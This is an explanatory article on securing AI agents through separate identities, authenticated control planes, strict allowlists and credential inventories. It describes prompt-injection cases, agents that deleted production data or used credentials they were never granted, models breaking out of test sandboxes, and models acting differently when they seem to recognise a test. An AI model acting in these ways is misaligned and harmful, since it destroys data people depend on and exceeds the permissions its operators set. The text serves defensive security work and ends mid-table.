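# Securing AI agents with separate identities, control-plane authentication and strict allowlists

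## Background: agents, credentials and the three defences

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, run a command or send a message. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves any action to the person reading its answer, an agent acts by itself, often over many steps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also defines agents by their memory between steps and their ability to change their surroundings.

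Most actions of this kind need somebody's authority. A database or code host performs a request only if the request carries a credential, which is data the service accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a key, token or certificate. Many agents use the credentials of the developer who started them. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says this is already common and objects that it destroys accountability, because when a person and a program share a credential, the record cannot show which of them acted.

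Security engineers can secure AI agents with three defences that are older than agents themselves. They can give the agent its own identity and credentials, authenticate everyone who can command or configure it, and block any action that isn't on a list of permitted actions.

Suppose a developer, Alice, runs an agent that fixes bugs. It reads her team's issue tracker, where users and colleagues report faults. It edits one code repository, runs the tests, and reads the database of the staging system, a copy used for testing. When it has a fix, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it enters the main code. The agent must never touch production, the live system that customers use, but Alice can log in to it. If she starts the agent from her own terminal, where it has access to her credentials, an instruction not to touch production may be the only safeguard.

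### One tool call, from the model to the database

Someone reports that exports fail for orders with no items. To fix this, the agent needs to look at such an order in staging, which it does as follows.

1. The surrounding program, ordinary code that Alice's team runs, sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the form of its arguments.
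2. The model returns a structured request: the name `query_staging`, say, with arguments that pick out orders whose item count is zero. Nothing has run yet.
3. The surrounding program takes the name and arguments out of the response and runs the matching function.
4. That function connects to the staging database and attaches a credential.
5. The database checks the credential, then returns the rows or refuses.
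6. The program adds the outcome to the conversation and calls the model again. This goes on until the model returns a final answer in place of another request, or something else stops the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. Ordinary code uses the credential at step 4. The model doesn't need it, so a well-built agent keeps the key out of the model's text. Many agents are not well built, however. NIST's post notes that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent with a tool for shell commands can read those files.

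Between steps 2 and 3, the program has an action it has not yet carried out, so this is a natural place for a check. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it. The database receives only the credential and the query, so it treats any query sent with Alice's credential as Alice's, whatever led to it.

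Anthropic instead runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and a search has usually finished before Alice's program receives anything. A check inside her program comes too late for those calls, so she has to decide what to allow when she enables the tool.

### What the Model Context Protocol does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover and call external tools, so a team does not have to write a separate connector for each service. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). MCP distinguishes hosts, clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The host is the application that contains the model, here Alice's agent. A server is a program that offers tools, such as those of the issue tracker, and a client is the component inside the host that communicates with a server. Model Context Protocol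 (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

An MCP tool call is a short message containing the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, calls over HTTP also carry the tool's name in a header. A tool gateway is a component outside the agent that every tool call must pass through and that allows or refuses each call. With the header, it can make that decision based on the tool's name without reading the message body. But the arguments are normally still in the body, so if one tool called `query` serves both staging and production, the name alone is not enough to decide whether to allow a call.

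How a server receives credentials depends on where it runs. For a remote server that uses the protocol's authorisation scheme, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires every HTTP request to carry a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, in its header. The server must verify that the token is meant for it and must not accept or pass on any other. A local server, which the host starts on the same machine, should take its credentials from the environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025), an engineer's blog post, reproduces the set-up of several official servers. GitHub's server reads a personal access token from the environment, and the server for Grafana, a monitoring product, reads a service account token. A personal access token belongs to a person, so an agent that uses GitHub's server with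 Alice's token acts as Alice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines a message format but makes authorisation optional, so a reviewer can't tell who can send messages to a tool just from knowing that it uses MCP.

### Names, checks and lists

A request reaches a service under some name, say `repair-agent`. Stating the name is identification, verifying it is authentication, and granting rights to it is authorisation. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of such rights a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. When the repair agent uses Alice's login, the principal is Alice. The agent then has no rights of its own to narrow and no name of its own to look up in a log. In its post, NIST instead asks for each agent to have a unique identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the user or system that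 operates it.

Authentication can be weak even where it exists. A bearer token shows that the sender holds it, but according to NIST's post, this does not prove the sender's identity.

Least privilege means that a program should run with the fewest rights its job requires. The repair agent needs write access to one repository, read access to the issue tracker and staging, and the right to run tests and open pull requests. It should have no access to production. Complete mediation means that every request is checked, including requests made during start-up and recovery and requests identical to one approved a minute ago. If Alice's team withdraws a right at noon, a system that saves time by reusing an approval from 11:59 will still allow access.

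An allowlist permits only the actions it names, while a denylist permits everything except the actions it names. They differ most when the person writing the list forgets something. Suppose Alice's denylist forbids connections to `prod-db`, and next month a colleague adds a second production database, `prod-db-2`. The agent can reach it if its credential works there, and perhaps nobody notices. An allowlist that names only the staging database blocks `prod-db-2` without any edit. If Alice forgets an entry on the allowlist, the agent fails at some legitimate task, and she will hear about it the same day.

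A very simple allowlist is the `allowed_tools` setting in OpenAI's API, which restricts the model to some of the tools it has. The setting works by tool name, so permitting a tool that runs any shell command permits every command the tool will accept.

All of this concerns tool calls, which go from the agent out to the services. People reach the agent through a separate path, the control plane, which is the part of the system they use to start agents, command them, configure them and set their permissions. It can be a web dashboard, a chat channel or a configuration file. Anyone who can write to it may be able to add an entry to the allowlist, or may not need to, since the agent will do permitted work on request. Even a perfect gateway for outgoing calls does not help much if anybody on the network can use the dashboard.

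### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The attacker does not have to be a user of the agent. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as carriers. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that clones a popular project and sets it up. The project's README contains a line telling the AI to download and execute a program, and the assistant does so with its shell tool. For Alice, the obvious carrier is the issue tracker, where an outsider could file a plausible bug report whose last line asks for the contents of the customer table "to help reproduce the fault".

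The weakness arises because a model receives Alice's instructions and the words of a bug report as one sequence, then predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that, inside the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form, by sending their own command and the user's data to the database separately. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* surveys attempts to do something similar for models, such as marking which text is data, and observes that they try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one.

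Poireault (*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Zorz (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026) reported in November that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack.

The NCSC proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One day a user named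 the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy cannot find a faulty line of code. The debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody else later added the licence. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler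 a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The repair agent can be misused in the same way as the compiler. The outsider who files the bug report cannot read the staging database, but the agent can, and the report steers the agent into using its authority for the outsider's purpose. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler because the compiler expected only a file name from its user, while any sentence in any issue can influence what a model does.

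Hardy also asks the reader to show that access lists, which specify who may use which file, do not solve the problem. The same applies to allowlists of actions. If the list permits the agent to comment on issues, it permits both the comment Alice would want and the one the outsider asked for. A strict list limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but the agent is just as easy to confuse. This is consistent with the NCSC's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection and to consider whether a language model belongs in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

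### Four failures

Prompt injection is one way the repair agent can cause harm. Even without an attacker, the agent can misread a task and delete files it should have repaired. NIST warns in its post that agents with broad access may delete whole datasets or codebases. A thief can also copy the agent's credential from a log and use it without going through the agent. Finally, an outsider who reaches the control plane can give the agent orders, and the agent will follow them because it is working as designed.

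| Failure | Own identity, narrow credentials | Authenticated control plane | Strict allowlist | Still possible within granted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is misled | Limits the harm to the agent's own rights | No direct effect | Refuses actions off the list | Sabotaged code in the one repository; staging data in a pull request |
| The agent errs | Limits the harm in the same way | No direct effect | Refuses actions off the list | A bad fix; deleted work in the one repository |
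| A thief has its credential | Limits what the thief gains; Alice's team can revoke it without locking Alice out | Helps only if the credential also opens the control plane | Helps only if the thief's requests must pass the gateway | Whatever the credential permits, until it expires or the team revokes it |
| An outsider commands it | Limits the harm to the agent's own rights | Refuses the outsider's commands | Refuses actions off the list, if the outsider cannot edit the list | Permitted work on the orders of anyone with a stolen login |

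The defences depend on one another. An allowlist for the repair agent needs a principal to apply to, and it stays strict only if outsiders cannot rewrite it. Some of Dehghantanha's attackers, however, do not fit the table well. An insider with a valid login passes every authentication check, and a poisoned software package can run inside the agent's program and bypass any checks there.

The last column is the hard one because, as Chu points out, harm can come from a combination of actions that the agent has permission to take individually. Alice's agent may read the staging database and open pull requests. If staging holds copies of real customer records and outsiders can read the repository, the agent could publish the records using only those two permissions, and an allowlist that checks each call separately would allow both. Alice's team could limit the query tool to a few harmless columns.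 It could also keep real customer records out of staging, which would protect them even if all three defences failed.

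## Listing what an agent can reach from a developer's session

When Alice starts the repair agent from her terminal, the operating system runs it as one of her own programs, inside her developer session. A developer session is a logged-in user's working environment, including its files, keys and logins. On an ordinary laptop, the agent can read nearly every file she can read and run nearly every command she can run. Nobody chose to grant these rights, so there is usually no written record of them. Alice has to list them before she can decide which to take away.

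### Taking the inventory

The list should start from the task, because someone who looks through the laptop first tends to find a use for everything on it. The repair agent needs the tracker, one repository, the tests, staging and pull requests. If its model runs on a provider's servers, Alice should also list a key for calling the model, which is easy to forget because no tool uses it.

Alice then searches her session from the same terminal where she starts the agent. She should do this by hand or with a simple script, and write down names and locations but never the secrets themselves. If she asks the agent to search, the secrets may end up in the model's text and in the logs.

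1. List the environment variables, since whatever Alice's terminal loads at login passes to the agent. In the Bash shell, `compgen -e` prints their names without their values.
2. Look for key files, mostly in hidden folders of the home directory. The folder `.ssh` holds keys for logging in to servers and code hosts. A passphrase on such a key protects less than people expect, because a helper program often keeps the unlocked key in memory and uses it for any of Alice's programs that ask. `ssh-add -l` lists the keys in that helper.
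3. List the cloud profiles, which are named sets of credentials that a cloud provider's command-line tool keeps on disk. A default profile that points at staging does not confine the agent, since it can pick another profile by adding an option to its command.
4. Write down the browser logins. After Alice logs in, a website gives her browser a cookie and accepts that cookie in place of her password and second factor. An agent with a tool that controls her browser is therefore Alice on every site where she is still logged in.
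5. Check which command-line tools are already signed in. GitHub's tool `gh` and the server-management tool `kubectl` attach a credential by themselves, so the agent can use it without ever reading it. `gh auth status` prints the account in use.
6. Search the repository, including its history. Removing a password from the current version of a file leaves it in every earlier version. Settings files that developers deliberately keep out of version control still sit in the working folder, where the agent can read them. Build configuration needs a look too. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* recalls that a malicious prompt got into Amazon's Q extension for a code editor in 2025, which Amazon traced to a GitHub token with too wide a scope in the project's build settings.

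For each entry, Alice records the service, the owner, the expiry date, what the credential permits and which part of the task needs it. The permissions take the most work. A token's name reflects what its creator intended, so she has to look up what it actually permits on the service's settings page or in its documentation. If neither is clear, she should assume the token permits everything the account can do.

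Some credentials give access to others. If the agent can open the team's password store, everything in the store belongs on the list, and so do any new credentials it could create with the ones it has. Some systems require no credential, such as an internal dashboard that accepts connections from any computer on the company network.

An agent can also prompt the user for more input during a task through elicitation, a feature of MCP. NIST warns that elicitation can be used to request a user's credentials, although MCP's own guidance advises against using it for sensitive information. If Alice types a password in response, the inventory will not include it because it was never stored on her laptop.

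### Alice's laptop

Suppose Alice's search turns up the following.

| Place | What is there | What it permits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Addresses, with passwords, of the staging database and the production database | Reading and writing in both | Reading in staging |
| Key files | One SSH key | Writing to thirty repositories; logging in to two production servers | Writing to one repository |
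| Cloud profiles | `staging` and `production` | Creating and deleting servers and databases in each | Nothing |
| Browser logins | Issue tracker, email, payroll, the cloud provider's console | Whatever Alice can do on each site, including in production | Reading the issue tracker |
| Signed-in tools | `gh` and `kubectl` | Opening and merging pull requests; restarting production services | Opening pull requests |
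| Repository | A payment provider's live key, in a settings file from two years ago | Refunding real customers | Nothing |

All six places contain a way into production. Alice probably remembered the database password, which she put there during an outage in the spring and never removed. She is less likely to have thought of the SSH key, because she uses it every day for something else. If she deletes the password and tells her team that the agent can no longer reach production, she is wrong, because the other five places still give it a way in.

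Each credential also grants more access than the task requires. The staging password allows writes when the agent only needs to read, the SSH key opens twenty-nine repositories the agent doesn't need, and the `gh` login can merge pull requests that a colleague is supposed to review. Removing old secrets therefore solves only part of the problem, because the remaining credentials give the agent Alice's rights, which cover a much larger job than its own.

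### The case for sharing, and the case against

Alice could read this table and still let the agent use her session, because that works within minutes and she doesn't have to ask an administrator for a new account. NIST concedes that running agents locally is convenient and that many developers prefer it. A commenter on NIST's post from Atsign, a company that promotes its own system of agent keys, describes such habits as "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

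A better argument than convenience for letting an agent use Alice's session is that the agent cannot do anything Alice could not do herself. A separate account may lack that limit. If the whole team can give the agent orders and its account has overly broad rights, a junior colleague could use it to read data they are not allowed to open, which is the confused deputy problem again. Sharing Alice's session may do little harm for a short job that she watches, on a laptop with no access to production.

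On Alice's actual laptop, though, the limit is far too high. Her employer gave her access to production because it knew that she can tell which database is live, that she thinks before deleting anything, and that her manager can ask her about it afterwards. These reasons don't apply to a program that uses her login. NIST adds that agents work much faster than people, try several paths to a goal, and may look for flaws or forgotten credentials to gain further rights, even when their own authorisation is narrow. An unused key in an old file is a small risk while only Alice could come across it, but the risk grows once an agent reads the whole folder looking for a way past an error message.

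Sharing credentials also amounts to impersonation, which means acting with another party's credential so that the service attributes the action only to that party. Many companies rely on rules that treat each account as a separate person. Suppose Alice's team requires a second account to approve every change, and she gives the agent its own account but leaves her `gh` login within its reach. The agent could open a pull request under its own name and approve it under hers. The code host would record a separate author and approver, even though one program did both.

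The same confusion makes it unclear from the logs who acted. If the database records that `alice` deleted 400 rows at 14:05 on Tuesday, from Alice's laptop, neither Alice nor her employer can prove whether she or the agent did it. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that the person cannot credibly deny it. According to NIST, sectors such as finance and health care particularly depend on it. A better log format (covered in a later section) does not help much here, because the database receives only the credential.

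Other safeguards assume a person is at the keyboard. A second factor protects the login, but the agent acts after Alice has logged in. Some consoles make users type a database's name before deleting it, which works because it makes people stop and read, but a model can produce the name as easily as any other word. Prompts that ask Alice to approve each step do put a person back in the loop, until she gets tired of them and approves everything.

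Review by colleagues is also less dependable than the rule book suggests. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-checking tool and benefits from worry about unchecked code, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also concern code quality, not how many developers share credentials with agents. NIST calls that practice common in a post based on public comments and talks with people in the field, but gives no count.

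### Kiro: a role that permitted too much

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a disruption involving its own coding agent, Kiro. According to GeekWire's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

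In a public response, Amazon blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

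Amazon disputes the blame more than the events. As TechTarget observes, Amazon neither confirms nor denies the deletion in its statement. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. The claims of a deletion and a 13-hour interruption come from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and both are likely but unconfirmed.

Amazon's spokesperson told The Stack that "an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and called this a matter of access control, not AI autonomy. But this is a risk of sharing a session, because the agent works with the engineer's permissions, which in this case were wider than people at the company thought. Amazon is right that an engineer could have done the same damage by hand. However, an engineer is unlikely to use a permission they don't know about, while an agent that tries one route after another may well find it.

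The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise. If so, somebody either approved the change or had relaxed the setting, and neither makes it safer to let an agent use the engineer's role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack points out that Amazon did not say whether this covers access by agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health-care technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

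### PocketOS: a token with a misleading purpose

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Nearly everything known about how it happened comes from a long account on X by Jer Crane, the company's founder and chief executive. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retells his account.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming environment with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the token it needed among company files unrelated to the job. Somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting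 volumes. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

An inventory that listed PocketOS's credentials by purpose could have missed this danger, because it would have labelled the token "domain settings", which sounds low-risk. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of the token's wider powers when PocketOS created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. This is why Alice should treat a token as all-powerful until the service's documentation shows otherwise.

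Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers, and outsiders cannot easily check his statements about what PocketOS knew. Railway's documentation does confirm where it kept the backups. The agent's "confession", which drew much of the attention, is weaker evidence. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. A model produces such an account afterwards, the same way it produces any other text, so the account may not describe what led to the deletion.

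Cursor's system rules forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. This was in effect a denylist, meant to prevent a different kind of accident. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a Git command, so an agent could have followed the rule exactly and still deleted the data.

When heise online reported the case, PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup and filling the gaps from emails, payment records and calendars. It later recovered the data. The OECD's incident monitor puts the outage at 30 hours in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, but an AI system wrote that summary, so the number is only a rough guide.

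Neither the Kiro case nor the PocketOS case involved an attacker. According to the available accounts, each agent was trying to finish its work and had access to a credential with broader permissions than the credential's owners realised.

### How often models use access that nobody gave them

Two incidents cannot show how common this behaviour is, but model developers do test for it. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the release of Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the comparison. Mythos 5.2 is not open to everyone, but Fable 5.2,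 which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

This is a large improvement, from about two scenarios in five to about one in thirty. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries it has been given. However, the percentages don't directly measure Alice's risk. The count combines files with credentials, and Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose. Ordinary work may offer far fewer opportunities to overstep, but Alice's laptop is not a strong sandbox either.

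A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, which is separate from the sandbox scenarios. Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. If the same awareness influenced behaviour in the sandbox scenarios, the true rate could be higher than 3.1%.

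Monitoring real work avoids some of this difficulty. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, the previous version, and found that the model overstepped its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (a completion is one response from the model). In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal. But agents produce many completions. If Alice's agent calls the model 200 times for each bug and handles ten bugs a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one overstep every five days. Most would probably be harmless, but the harmful one at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

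Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude overstepped. In one group of cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that was behind a token or a fee. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

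More serious incidents happened in tests of cybersecurity skill. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The disclosure prompted a review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Models in such tests are meant to look for ways into computers, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a repair agent would try. They do show that current models can get through a barrier their own developers thought adequate, and Alice's barrier is a sentence asking the agent to stay out of production.

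### Reducing what is in reach

Alice should start by removing credentials. Each one she removes makes one kind of accident impossible whichever model she uses, while a better model only makes an accident less likely on each task. She can delete the old production password from her terminal settings, because nobody needs it there. Deleting the payment key from the repository's latest version would leave it in the history, so she or a colleague has to revoke it at the payment provider.

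Alice needs some of these logins for her own work, so she cannot delete them all, and the agent has to run somewhere that lacks them. NIST suggests a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files and settings. Alice's team would put the one repository and the test tools into the container and leave her home folder out. Two shortcuts commonly undo this protection. One is to make the whole home folder visible inside the container so that the tools find their settings. The other is to connect the container to the helper program that holds her unlocked SSH key, which lets the agent log in to the production servers without reading the key file.

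To check the result without relying on Alice's notes, a reviewer can repeat the six searches from inside the container and compare the findings with the inventory. Every credential in the container should have a matching line in the task, and a harmless attempt to connect to each production system should fail. The reviewer can also ask Alice which services she used last week and how she logged in to them. If she mentions a login that is missing from her laptop's inventory, the search was not thorough enough. The team should repeat the check whenever somebody adds a tool or changes the container, because the inventory only covers what was reachable on the day it was made.

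The container still needs one credential for the repository and another for the staging database. If Alice copies in her own, the agent can no longer refund customers or restart production services with `kubectl`, but it can still write to thirty repositories, and every change will be attributed to her.

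## Giving the agent an identity of its own

To stop using Alice's credentials, the agent needs its own identity, an identifier that a service can authenticate, grant rights to and revoke without changing any person's account. Alice's team can create one in several ways, some of which isolate the agent less than people expect.

### Five kinds of identity

| Kind | What it separates | Who issues it | What it costs to run |
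|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system user | The agent's files and processes from Alice's, on one machine | The machine's administrator | Little for one machine; the same work again for each further one |
| Service account (an account for a program) | The agent's actions from Alice's, at one service or cloud provider | The administrator of that service | An account at each service, usually with a stored secret to protect and replace |
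| OAuth client (an application registered with a server that issues access tokens) | One application from another | Whoever runs the token server | One registration per application, usually with a secret or key |
| Directory entry made for agents | Agents from people and from ordinary programs, wherever the company's directory is in use | The company's identity team | Often a licence, and somebody's time to keep the entries accurate |
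| Workload identity (an identity based on where and how a program runs) | One running program from another | An identity service that the company or its cloud provider runs | Servers and rules to maintain, but no long-lived secret in the program |

A separate operating-system user is the quickest kind of identity to set up. If the agent runs as the user `repair`, the operating system can stop it from opening Alice's home folder. But that user exists only on one machine, so the agent still needs another way to log in to the code host.

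A service account gives the agent its own identity, as long as the account is new. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a plausible hypothetical case in which a team on a tight deadline runs a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules, and the agent has also changed suppliers' bank details. Alice's team could make the same mistake. If it lent the repair agent an existing account, such as a `build-bot` account that releases new versions to production, the agent would no longer act as Alice but could reach production again.

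An OAuth client often identifies a product, so every team that uses the product may appear under one name. If Alice logs in through the client, the token usually carries her authority too. A later section covers this delegation.

Directory entries for agents are newer. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which lists agents in the same directory as a company's staff, and Amazon introduced AgentCore Identity, which gives agents workload identities and stores the tokens they need for outside services. Many smaller vendors now compete with them. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 tools on 17 November 2026, 14 of them commercial. Since October, one vendor, Aembit, has offered to give each employee's personal agent an identity that is tied to the employee but that the company can revoke separately. Another vendor, BeyondTrust, distinguishes the agent's actions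 from the user's on the same computer. The index checks its entries against vendors' websites and other public sources, but it marks its own lab tests of both products as pending, so the list is better evidence of what vendors offer than of how well their products work.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises companies to extend their existing identity systems rather than build separate ones for agents. With a second directory, companies would have to remove old entries from two places. The coalition's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) matches the type of identity to the risk. It accepts long-lived service accounts only for old systems or simple, low-risk agents, prefers short-lived identities for the rest, and recommends using hardware to protect the keys of the riskiest agents.

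The repair agent counts as highly capable on the coalition's scale because it plans several steps by itself. Its risk depends largely on what data staging holds. If staging holds copies of real customer records, the agent belongs in the strictest class, which includes capable agents that process personal data. Alice's team could probably justify a milder class if the records are invented. That class requires short-lived, narrow tokens and monitoring for unusual access.

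The team will need more than one kind of identity. It can use the container and a separate operating-system user to keep files separate, and a workload identity to prove which program is requesting access. The code host probably doesn't accept the company's workload identities directly, so the agent needs an account there.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE, step by step

The first credential is the hardest to provide safely. If Alice's team puts a password in the container so that the agent can log in to the system that issues its other credentials, a thief can copy the password. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard that avoids this problem by identifying a program through facts about its machine and process that can be checked without relying on the program itself. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent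 Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), names SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called the SPIRE Agent, although it contains no language model.

1. **Registration.** An administrator creates an entry on the server that links an identifier to a set of conditions. The repair agent's identifier could be `spiffe://example.com/agents/orders/repair-agent`. The first part, `example.com`, is the trust domain, meaning the organisation whose server vouches for the name. The company chooses the rest, and `orders` is Alice's team. The conditions might be that the program runs on the machine `build-7`, as the user `repair`, from a container image with a particular hash (a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change).
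2. **Attestation of the machine.** When the helper starts on `build-7`, it has to prove to the server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it can send a document signed by the cloud provider. On a machine the company owns, it can use a security chip or a single-use token from the administrator. The server checks the proof and gives the helper an identity of its own.
3. **Attestation of the process.** The ordinary code around the model connects to the helper through a local channel and sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end. It then looks up that process's user and container image and compares them with the registered conditions.
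4. **Issue.** If every condition matches, the program receives a short-lived identity document, usually a certificate that contains the identifier and the server's signature. It also receives a private key, which the helper generated on `build-7` and never sent to the server.
5. **Use.** The program presents the certificate to a service and proves that it holds the private key by signing with it. The service checks both signatures, then looks up what this identifier may do.
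6. **Renewal.** A certificate lasts one hour by default. The helper requests a new one about halfway through and passes it to the program, which can keep running.

A stolen certificate is useless without its key, and a thief who copies both has at most an hour to use them. SPIRE can also issue signed bearer tokens, which a thief can use without a key.

Anyone with full control of `build-7` can still make another process look like the repair agent and collect its certificate. Alice probably has that much control over her own laptop, so the agent is safer on a machine that she does not administer. Loose conditions are also a risk, because an entry that names only the machine lets every program on it obtain the agent's identity.

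A tool that runs shell commands creates a less obvious gap. The model's commands run as the same user and in the same container as the program that called the model, so they meet the same conditions and can also request the certificate. Alice's team can close this gap by running the commands in a second container that has no connection to the helper.

The SPIRE server also has to stay available. If it is down for more than an hour, certificates expire and the agent stops. SPIRE is a lot to maintain for one agent on one machine, and a team whose programs all run at one cloud provider can get a similar result from the provider's built-in workload identities. SPIRE makes more sense for a company with many programs spread over several providers.

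Giving an agent its own identity becomes harder when the agent crosses into other organisations. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* says each platform it examines works inside a single trust domain, where one system issues the identity and can follow every step the agent takes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, has a working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). NIST describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth.

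### How many agents should share an identity

In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked the public whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, which data are essential, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By then NIST was planning a project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents in practice. It has released a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE (SI stands for "super intelligence"). NIST had also promised a post on the principles behind durable agent identity, and in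 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The choice between fixed and changing identities has practical consequences even in a small company. Suppose three teams use the repair agent, each on its own repository. Each team runs four copies at once and replaces them every day, and each fixes ten bugs a day.

| One identity for each | Permissions | Logs | Identities to manage |
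|---|---|---|---|
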